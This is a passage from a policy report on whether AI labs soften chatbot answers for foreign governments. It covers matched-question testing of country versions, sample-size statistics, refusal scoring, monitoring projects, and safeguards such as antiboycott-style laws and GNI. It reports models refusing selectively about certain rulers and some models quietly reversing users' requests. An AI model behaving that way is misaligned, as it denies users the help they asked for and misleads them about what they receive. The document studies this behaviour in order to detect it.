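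Outsiders can check some of these signs now, but others need a leak, a lawsuit or an auditor.

| Sign | What outsiders can check | What needs inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Growth from one state | Company accounts, announced contracts | Contract values and sales forecasts |
| Computing power that is hard to move | Satellite images, building plans | Spare capacity and what runs at the site |
| One official in several roles | Board lists, signing ceremonies | Whether negotiators linked the deals |
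| Local staff or data | Job advertisements, storage options | Access rights and encryption keys |
| Different country versions | Consumer chatbots and public APIs | Versions for officials, hidden instructions |
| Omissions without notice | Answers checked against a list of facts | Who decided on the omission |
| Discouraged staff | Little, apart from leaks | Written guidance, rejected drafts |
| Overruled safety teams | Almost nothing | Shelved measures and the reasons for them |
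| Changed positions | Archived policies, testimony | Discussions before the change |

### How to test for differences between versions

A researcher can test whether the version of a chatbot sold in the UAE protects the Emirati government by asking it matching questions about that government and others, changing only the names. The researcher might ask, "What do critics say about how the UAE treats dissidents?" and then ask the same about Jordan and Portugal. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this method on ten models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, setting identical requests in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China.

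The researcher asks both versions every question in Arabic and English, starting a new conversation each time. Repeating the same questions every month gives a record from before and after any deal. The table shows the percentage of questions refused in a made-up example.

| | Questions about the UAE | Questions about other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Version sold in the UAE | 15% | 5% |
| Global version | 5% | 5% |

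The Emirati version refuses questions about the UAE 10 percentage points more often and questions about other governments no more often, so the extra caution is specific to the UAE. If it had also refused 14 percent of the questions about other governments, a rise of 9 points, only 1 point of the UAE increase would be specific to the UAE, and the version would probably just be more cautious about politics in general.

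A test also has to use the right location. *Location, Location, Generation* (2026) found in API tests that ChatGPT relied on the location a user declares, while Gemini relied on the network the request came from. It warns that a tool which only declares a city will get Gemini's answers for the country where the tool runs. Results can also differ between the app and the API. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Gemini returned error messages far more often in its web app than through its API.

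### How many questions it takes

To tell a 5 percent refusal rate from a 15 percent one, the researcher needs about 140 independent questions per group. The usual approximation is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of questions in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 7.85 comes from two common choices, 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. At 5 percent significance, the test wrongly reports a difference 5 percent of the time when there is none. At 80 percent power, it detects a real difference of this size 80 percent of the time. With rates of 0.05 and 0.15, the bracket is 0.175 and the squared difference is 0.01, so n is about 137. A slightly more exact formula gives 141. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this kind of calculation.

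Smaller differences take many more questions to detect. Telling 5 percent from 10 percent takes more than 430 questions per group. Checking that the gap is specific to the UAE also takes more questions, because all four percentages in the table are uncertain. The made-up result above would need about 210 in each of the four cells.

These figures are for unrelated groups. When both versions answer the same questions, the researcher can compare the answers pair by pair, which usually requires fewer answers. In an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a third.

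The questions also have to be independent. A model that refuses to discuss the ruling family's wealth will probably refuse a reworded version of the question, so the second refusal adds little information. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of related questions in each set, and ρ is how strongly their results correlate, from 0 for unrelated questions to 1 for questions that always get the same result. Suppose the researcher writes 28 questions in five wordings each, for 140 in all, and ρ is 0.8. The design effect is 4.2, so the 140 questions give about as much information as 33 independent ones. The researcher would need about 118 different questions in five wordings each to match 140 independent ones. Miller found that on one reading test, allowing for related questions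 tripled the margin of error.

Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly shows how consistently it answers that question, but not how it treats other subjects. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked each question in 100 separate conversations, but this repetition did not expand their sample of 145 questions to 14,500.

A researcher who tests 20 governments at 5 percent significance has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm even if the chatbot treats them all alike. The simplest remedy is to name the government of interest before looking at the answers. Otherwise, the researcher needs a stricter threshold for each comparison.

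### Scoring the answers

A program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" to find refusals is quick but makes mistakes, which may not be spread evenly across countries. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) checked 67 responses that such a filter had flagged and found that 63 were real refusals. The other four were full answers that contained a refusal phrase, all about North Korea. Such errors could make a chatbot appear to protect one government.

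Filters also miss evasions. Liu and colleagues found that models shifted from refusing to deflecting when questions were in Chinese. A better method is to list the facts a full answer should contain, then have people mark the ones present without knowing which version wrote the answer.

### Why a difference doesn't reveal the motive

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions and gets its money from a trust that Meta funds, ran the closest published test to this one. In March 2026 it asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten countries, five of which punish such criticism. The models refused 34 percent of requests about those five countries and 14 percent about the others, although the Board sent its requests in English from Australia, where the criticism is legal. The models refused to give political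 opinions 41 percent of the time for both groups, so the gap was not simply due to greater caution about the first group.

Commercial pressure doesn't explain individual companies' results well. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money, yet its Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticizing Saudi Arabia's crown prince. Grok 4 Fast didn't refuse a flyer or poem about any country, though xAI has a Saudi investor and a planned Saudi data center. Several models were also unusually reluctant to criticize Taiwan's leaders, which Beijing is unlikely to have asked for. They may have learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject whatever the request.

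The Board did not identify a cause, and several besides money are possible. A model may have absorbed a government's view from its training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues showed in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that this can happen with state media. A model may refuse to write a protest flyer because it associates protest in that country with danger to the user. It may also not know who a minor politician is, which *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* found to be the reason for some apparent refusals.

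Refusals also vary between languages on subjects unrelated to politics. When researchers told Apertus, a small model, that it was working for a supreme court, it refused 32 requests about violence in French but two in German, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026). A researcher who found a similar gap between Arabic and English might wrongly blame a Gulf contract.

A change soon after a deal would be better evidence, but coincidences are common. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4.1's refusals on one topic, Israel's global image, rose from 20 to 60 percent between August 18 and September 1, 2025. Ceasefire talks were in the news, so outside pressure seemed possible. But GPT-5 showed no such rise, and the study used only about ten pages of text per topic, so the jump may have been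 from two pages to six. The paper presented the result as a lead for journalists to follow. A matched test can likewise show which dates and decisions to ask about when examining a lab's contracts.

### Who is already watching

Dai and colleagues made that discovery with AI Watchman, a public tracker they built to detect changes that companies don't announce. Every two weeks it prompts models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 subjects and records which they refuse. It also detected a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion from zero to 20 percent in early September 2025. One weakness of the method is that models sometimes refuse because the text is long, which was the stated reason for 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals in the first round. The subjects come from an American polling organization and from research on Chinese censorship, so the researchers chose none for being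 sensitive in the Gulf.

SpeechMap, a volunteer project, measures how willing models are to help with controversial speech and ranks their developers. In one undated update, xAI came first, while OpenAI was 16th and Anthropic 18th out of 19. After one of its models did badly, xAI changed the model's standing instructions and asked for a retest. The score for the version that reasons before answering rose from 77.5 to 94.1 percent. Public monitoring can evidently influence a lab. But the ranking averages all of a developer's releases over about six months. If questions about one government made up 2 percent of the test and a lab began refusing them all, its score would fall by at most 2 points.

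*That Violates My Policies* (2025), from the free-expression group The Future of Free Speech, examines companies' rules and their models' answers, as well as AI laws in the European Union and five countries, including China and India. It found that companies' rules on hate speech and disinformation were generally vague, and that no company disclosed its training data or how it rewards answers in post-training. Some models also quietly reversed the user's request, which a count of refusals would miss. Asked for social media posts against a viewpoint, they wrote posts in favor of it 22 percent of the time.

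Labs also test themselves, and Anthropic reported a score of 94 percent on its own test of political even-handedness (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). A model can do well on such a test and still treat foreign governments differently, as Claude did in the Oversight Board's study. That study also calls for some caution. According to its text, Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the flyers or poems, but one of its tables gives that model a 25 percent refusal rate for Taiwan. The Board also ran only one round of tests, and it tested underlying models rather than the chatbots most people use.

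None of these projects regularly compares a chatbot's Gulf version with its global one on questions about Gulf rulers. The four-cell test above needs only about 850 answers, which one person could score in under 30 hours at two minutes each. It is best to start before the next deal.

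## Safeguards and how well they have worked

Monitoring can reveal a concession after a lab has made it, but most other safeguards act earlier. In the formula above, a company gives way when p × L is greater than C. A safeguard can therefore lower the chance of retaliation (p), reduce the profit a government can threaten (L) or make giving way more costly (C). Companies and governments have decades of experience with some of these methods, though little of it involves AI.

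### Reducing what a government can threaten

A lab could cap the share of its revenue or computing power that comes from any one state. A sensible cap on computing power depends on how much spare capacity the lab has. If a lab uses 85 percent of its chips at the busiest times, it can lose a country that hosts up to 15 percent of them without turning customers away. But idle chips are expensive, and a lab that is short of computing power will be tempted to use them without lowering the cap to match.

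The evidence for revenue caps is indirect because it comes from companies that had not adopted one. American studios turned down some of Beijing's requests once they expected less revenue from China, and Nvidia backed tighter export rules after its licensed sales there had stopped. A cap can miss links between businesses, since SpaceX could earn almost nothing from Grok in a country and still worry about Starlink's license there. The managers who set a cap can also raise it when a market becomes attractive.

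A lab can also prepare an exit plan for moving its work out of a country, wiping the model weights stored there and protecting its local employees. It would then lose less by leaving, so officials would have less to threaten it with.

Sandvine, a Canadian company whose equipment governments had used to block websites, left many authoritarian markets quickly. In February 2024 the United States restricted exports to the company over censorship in Egypt. That September Sandvine said it was leaving 56 countries that it considered undemocratic and had already left 32 of them, and in October the United States lifted the restrictions. The company is now called AppLogic Networks. In November 2026 it joined the Global Network Initiative (GNI), an industry human rights body, according to GNI's *News & Media Releases*. Sandvine probably had more to lose from American restrictions than from giving up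 those customers, so its exit is evidence for the effect of American pressure as much as for that of planning.

A lab can also sell shares to a state fund without giving it votes, a board seat or confidential information. These terms keep the state from learning about unreleased models or security weaknesses, but they barely change L, because the fund can still withhold money from the next round. American law encourages such terms, because an investor that gets a board seat or technical secrets at a sensitive company can face a national security review even if its stake is tiny. Anthropic's founders will control a majority in most shareholder votes, which protects the company from a takeover by investors. But a fund with no votes could still learn a lot if managers shared confidential information with it.

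### Committing in advance

A lab that publishes limits on how far it will adapt a model raises C, because critics can hold it to those limits. OpenAI published such limits in February 2026, with strict rules for consumer products and looser ones for versions that other organizations run. It also promised to identify any information it adds to an answer for localization. This promise is useful because a government may care more about inserting its own claims than about removing someone else's. OpenAI isn't publicly known to have turned down a government because of this policy, so outsiders can't judge how well it works.

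Anthropic's usage policy bars customers from using Claude to identify content for a government to censor, but it doesn't restrict how Anthropic itself may change Claude. Companies can also withdraw their promises. In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

Board approval for sensitive markets would take the decision away from the managers whose sales targets depend on it. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* recommends that boards oversee these risks, with regular reports from management. It also suggests that companies consider a detailed human rights assessment before entering or leaving certain countries.

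Google's planned Chinese search app, Dragonfly, stalled after the company's privacy team objected, which is the best evidence that requiring internal approval can matter. But the process worked only after someone leaked the project. Approval also achieves little when the person who wants the deal controls the board. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so its directors could hardly have overruled him on Chinese advertisers.

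### Making concessions visible

Notices of omitted content help users in the censored country directly, because those users then know to look elsewhere. The notices also raise C by reminding everyone what the company has agreed to. Google and later Yahoo used them in China, but governments can make such notices hard to keep. In 2012 Google began warning users in China when a search term was likely to break their connection. China's filters soon interfered with the warnings, and Google dropped them before the end of the year.

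Company reports on government requests let outsiders track how those requests change over time. Apple's reports revealed a steep rise in app removals in Russia, but publishing the numbers didn't stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on government requests for user data, which would not include a ministry's request that a lab soften an answer.

Protected reporting channels matter because employees often know about a concession long before anyone else. The employee who exposed Dragonfly had no such protection. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and bars retaliation against them. But it covers catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee who reported poor security for model weights in a foreign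 data center might be protected, but one who reported softened answers about a ruler almost certainly wouldn't be. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would also protect staff who report security lapses that could let foreigners acquire advanced AI.

| Safeguard | Publicly known at frontier labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published limits on localization | OpenAI |
| Notices of omitted content | Promised by OpenAI for its consumer products |
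| Reports of government requests | Google, Microsoft and Meta; OpenAI and Anthropic for user data |
| Board approval for sensitive markets | None |
| Caps on revenue or computing power from one state | None |
| State investors without votes or private information | Anthropic's founders can outvote investors; no lab is known to withhold private information |
| Prepared exit plans | None |
| Protected channels for staff | Large labs under California law, for catastrophic risks |

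"None" in this table means only that no lab is publicly known to have the safeguard. A lab would have good reason to keep an exit plan secret, because a government that knew the details could block it.

### Why joint refusal helps

Suppose two equally good AI labs want to enter a country whose market is worth $100 million in profit. The government will admit only labs that drop criticism of its ruler, and complying costs a lab $20 million in backlash at home. If both comply, they split the market, so lab A's profit depends on what lab B does.

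| Lab A's choice | If lab B refuses | If lab B complies |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $50 million if the government backs down, otherwise nothing | Nothing |
| Comply | $80 million | $30 million |

Each lab earns more by complying, whatever the other does, so both comply and make $30 million each. If both refused, the government would have to back down or do without them. The labs would earn more on average by refusing together than by complying together if the chance of the government backing down were above 60 percent. But each would still be tempted to break an agreement to refuse and take the whole market. A penalty of more than $80 million for complying would remove that temptation, even if the labs expected the government never to back down.

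The example leaves out local rivals. If two American labs refused the Chinese government's demands, it could use DeepSeek or Qwen instead. Joint refusal is more likely to work where a government wants the best models and only a few companies make them, although Chinese labs will compete for those customers too. American competition law may also forbid rivals from agreeing to refuse a customer.

Technology companies have come closest to joint refusal in Hong Kong. After Beijing imposed a national security law on the city in mid-2020, Facebook, Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Zoom all paused their handling of the authorities' requests for user data within days of each other. Hong Kong didn't expel any of them. A year later, an industry group that included Facebook, Google and Twitter warned that a planned law against publishing people's personal details could force its members to stop offering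 services there. The government passed the law anyway, and the companies stayed.

### The Global Network Initiative

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics, after Yahoo's cooperation with the Chinese authorities embarrassed the industry. By 2024 GNI had 106 members in 36 jurisdictions, according to its *GNI Annual Report 2024*.

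Its principles cover freedom of expression and privacy. When a government demands that a member company remove content or hand over data, the company should get the demand documented and check whether it is lawful and necessary. It should then interpret the demand narrowly, challenge it if it goes too far, and tell the affected users where the law allows.

The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment Toolkit* describes how GNI assesses companies every two to three years. An independent assessor reviews a company's procedures and real cases (eight in the standard format). Since 2024, a panel drawn at random from a committee of members has discussed the findings and made an initial decision. The board then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort and improving over time. GNI planned to assess 14 companies in the cycle that began in July 2024, up from 11 in the previous cycle.

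This test measures effort, so a company can pass even if it carries out a censorship order, provided it examined the order properly first. The Global Network Initiative's *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023) reports that all 11 of the earlier companies passed, including Google, Meta and Microsoft.

Two early members left in protest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, withdrew in 2013 after revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency, because it no longer trusted that corporate members were free to speak about their own privacy and security systems. New York University's business and human rights center left in 2016 over the terms on which GNI had admitted telecommunications companies. Labowitz and Posner (2016) wrote in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights explains decision to resign membership* that GNI "struggles to fulfill its most basic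 functions." GNI has grown a great deal since then but is still small, with revenue of $1.3 million in 2024.

Membership in the Global Network Initiative (GNI) hasn't reliably prevented concessions. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016) named LinkedIn as one of GNI's major members at a time when LinkedIn was censoring its Chinese service. Google was a member throughout its secret work on Dragonfly. In 2024 GNI publicly opposed Hong Kong's ban on a protest anthem, but Google's YouTube blocked 32 videos of the song for viewers in the city after a court order.

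Defenders of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) could answer that failures like these become public while successful resistance stays private. GNI's *Assessment Reports* page explains that it combines cases and makes some anonymous so that companies can keep pushing back on governments. That is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the companies resisted more than they would have without GNI.

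Google, Meta and Microsoft all had representatives on GNI's 2024 board, though Microsoft's was an alternate. Zoom, which closed the accounts of Chinese dissidents abroad in 2020, also had an alternate. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not on the board or among the 18 members that joined in 2024. Google and Meta also took part in the working group that produced GNI's brief on AI, but those three labs did not. GNI therefore includes most of the older companies that learned about government demands by running search and social media services, but apparently not the labs whose main business is AI models.

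### How the American antiboycott rules work

From the late 1940s, Arab League governments boycotted Israel and pressed foreign companies to do the same. An American exporter could keep its Arab customers by cutting ties with Israel, and its competitors faced the same temptation. Congress responded in the 1970s with two sets of rules, one enforced by the Commerce Department and the other by the Treasury. Gibson Dunn's *Antiboycott Compliance Enters a New Enforcement Era* (2026) explains how they apply today:

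1. A company receives a request connected with a foreign boycott that the United States hasn't approved. It may be a single line in a purchase order or a shipping form.
2. The company may not refuse to deal with the boycotted country or with blacklisted firms. It also may not provide information about its business with them. These bans extend to foreign subsidiaries under American control, with a few narrow exceptions.
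3. The company must report the request to the Commerce Department, even if it refused. Reports are due every quarter, and since 2023 they must name whoever made the request.
4. The department can fine the company up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Deliberate violations can lead to prosecution.
5. The Treasury can separately deny tax benefits to a company that took part in a boycott. One transaction can put the benefits for all its operations in that country at risk.
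6. Since March 2024 the Commerce Department has published a list of organizations that make such requests. It removes those that certify they have stopped.

The public penalties are small. The department announced four settlements in the first eight months of 2026, totaling $226,000. Boeing paid $41,000 because an employee had certified on a form for the 2019 Dubai Airshow that the company's display goods contained nothing of Israeli origin. MAAG Gala, a machinery company, paid $67,500 for failing to report 18 purchase orders from a customer in Qatar, although the orders totaled only about $115,000.

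Gibson Dunn calculated that every penalty fits a pattern of $20,500 for each piece of forbidden information and $3,750 for each unreported request. All four companies had reported themselves. Gibson Dunn sells advice on these rules. Matthew Axelrod, one of the alert's writers, ran export enforcement at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, when it announced the public list. He has reasons to stress the program's importance, but the settlements are public.

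American companies reported 2,166 requests in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. About two-thirds came from Malaysia, and 232 came from members of the Arab League. The rules contain exceptions for 2,002 of the requests, such as some to follow a country's own import rules. Another 40 were allowed for other reasons, and the remaining 124 were for something the law forbids. About a third of these (42) were later changed to something legal.

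Those 42 changes are the most useful figure for AI. In each case, the original demand was changed after it reached an American company, and the company didn't necessarily lose the sale. But firms compile these figures themselves, and a firm that quietly gives in has a reason not to report the request. The risk of being caught also looks low. Only one company paid an antiboycott penalty in that fiscal year, $44,750 out of about $108 million in civil penalties for export violations of all kinds.

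Some older evidence suggests that the threat of losing money changes behavior. In a 1997 working paper, the economist James Hines found that American firms were less willing to comply with boycott requests where the tax penalty would cost them more.

### Would a similar law work for censorship?

An antiboycott law gives a company a credible excuse to refuse a concession, because its sales manager can tell a foreign official that American law forbids it for the company and all its American competitors. A similar law on censorship would have the same effect for AI labs as the $80 million penalty in the example above. Fines of $20,500 would be too small, but the legal maximum of twice a transaction's value, or $200 million on a $100 million contract, could be enough.

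The exceptions also suggest what a law against complying with foreign censorship should permit. American companies may respect Qatar's ban on importing Israeli goods, but they may not certify that they have no business with Israel. A censorship compliance law could allow a lab to follow Emirati law when it answers users in the UAE, but forbid it to apply those limits to users in Toronto or to punish employees for what they say abroad. Such a law would have barred Zoom from closing American accounts at Beijing's request. It would also have barred the NBA from firing Daryl Morey at the request of Chinese officials, which the league refused to do. It would not have stopped LinkedIn from hiding profiles from users in China.

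The analogy with antiboycott law is weakest where nobody makes a request. Sony cut the Great Wall from *Pixels* without hearing from a Chinese official, so it would have had nothing to report. Boycott requests usually arrive in standard documents, which a company can search for words like "blacklist." Chinese film officials rarely leave such a record. If an antiboycott-style law led other governments to avoid leaving one too, reported demands could fall while the pressure stayed the same.

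An American ban on such concessions might also conflict with the First Amendment, because forbidding a lab to omit something is close to requiring the lab to say it. A law requiring labs to report foreign requests would be easier to defend in court. It wouldn't forbid any concessions, but it would collect evidence that nobody has now.

### Limits on film assistance, the EU's instrument and AI rules

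In December 2022, Congress took a narrower approach to films by barring the Pentagon from helping with a film if there is "demonstrable evidence" that it has complied, or is likely to comply, with a Chinese government demand to censor its content in a material way. Studios often need the Pentagon's help to film fighter jets or aircraft carriers. A studio can still make the cuts China demands, but it risks losing that help.

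No film is publicly known to have lost military help under this law, so its effect is hard to judge. Paramount had restored the Taiwanese flag in *Top Gun: Maverick* months before Congress passed the law. The law also applies only when there is a demand, so it doesn't cover edits that studios make on their own, and it doesn't affect comedies or dramas that don't need military help.

The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, is meant to lower p by making governments expect a response. It followed China's restrictions on trade with Lithuania, which had let Taiwan open a representative office under its own name. The European Commission investigates a complaint, and member states vote on whether coercion has occurred. The EU then tries to negotiate. If that fails, it can impose tariffs, restrict services and investment, or exclude the other country's firms from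 public contracts. The EU didn't use the instrument in its first two years.

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument covers economic pressure intended to change a policy of the EU or a member state. It could apply if China threatened a European AI lab's sales to make the EU drop a regulation. It probably couldn't apply if Chinese officials told the same lab to change its chatbot's account of Tiananmen, because they would be trying to change a company's behavior rather than a government's.

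Recent American measures on AI mostly address other problems. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the 2025 technology agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia as a way to let both countries invest in advanced American chips under strong security conditions. The commitments it mentions cover the chips but not what a model may say about a ruler. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for the government to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Extending those tests to the versions of their own models that American labs sell abroad would be a modest step and would fill much of the gap in monitoring of the Gulf.

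### What these laws could cost

If American law forbade labs to follow any foreign censorship rule, the ban could hurt the people it is supposed to help. Labs would have to leave countries that insist on such rules, and users there would be left with local services or none. An exception letting labs follow the rules for users in those countries would avoid this, but those users would get a censored model.

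Disclosure can endanger local staff. If a lab tells Washington that a particular Chinese police officer asked it to close an account, his colleagues could detain an engineer in Shanghai, even though the executives who signed the report are out of reach in California. A regulator could keep names secret and publish only totals after a delay, but that would help less in a small market, where officials could easily guess which company had reported them. In its brief, GNI tells boards to manage AI risks in ways that preserve the safety and liberty of personnel.

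Governments can also use such laws for their own ends. The antiboycott rules apply only to boycotts that the United States hasn't approved, so the US government can still impose its own. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and the order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. An agency could use such a rule against a model that repeats the Chinese government's claims, or against one that gives answers the White House dislikes. China's blocking order of May 2026, which forbids compliance with certain American sanctions, resembles the antiboycott rules in form. If more countries pass such laws, a lab could break one country's law by obeying another's.

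These are good reasons to start with reporting, let courts review any penalty, and apply the same duty to demands from every government, including the American one. They make a weaker case against having any law, because a lab that faces a foreign ministry alone has fewer ways to refuse its demands.

### Ranking the safeguards by evidence

The order below reflects how well the evidence supports each safeguard, which isn't the same as how much good it could do.

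1. **Laws that forbid a concession or give someone the right to challenge it.** The antiboycott rules have about 50 years of use behind them, and they come with official counts of requests that were changed. In England, Laura Murphy's threat to sue under a free speech law led Sheffield Hallam University to reverse its decision on her research, by her lawyers' account. The main doubt is whether the American rules would work for demands that nobody writes down.
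2. **Disclosure by staff and outside researchers.** Google ended Dragonfly after a leak, and Apple stopped applying mainland Chinese rules to engravings in Taiwan after Citizen Lab exposed the practice. Springer Nature kept its block in China despite the publicity, so exposure doesn't always work. The evidence is for disclosure itself, because the new legal protections for AI staff have little record so far.
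3. **Low dependence and a way out.** Film studios, Nvidia and Sandvine all behaved as one would expect if companies resist more when they have less to lose. Nobody has tested a formal cap, and in each case pressure from home may have mattered as much.
4. **Notices and reports of government requests.** They inform users and researchers, and Yahoo's notices suggest that the practice can spread. There is little sign that they reduce the number of concessions.
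5. **Joint refusal and GNI.** The logic is strong, but the record is mixed. Companies held together in Hong Kong in 2020 but not in 2021, and members of GNI have censored while they belonged to it.
6. **Board approval, limits on localization and restrictions on state investors.** Each addresses a real weakness, and the privacy team's role in Dragonfly gives some support to required approval. No public case shows one of these safeguards leading an AI lab to refuse a government.
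7. **Film-assistance limits and the Anti-Coercion Instrument.** Either may deter some pressure without anyone having to use it, but successful deterrence leaves few traces. Neither was designed for a government that wants a chatbot to give a different answer.
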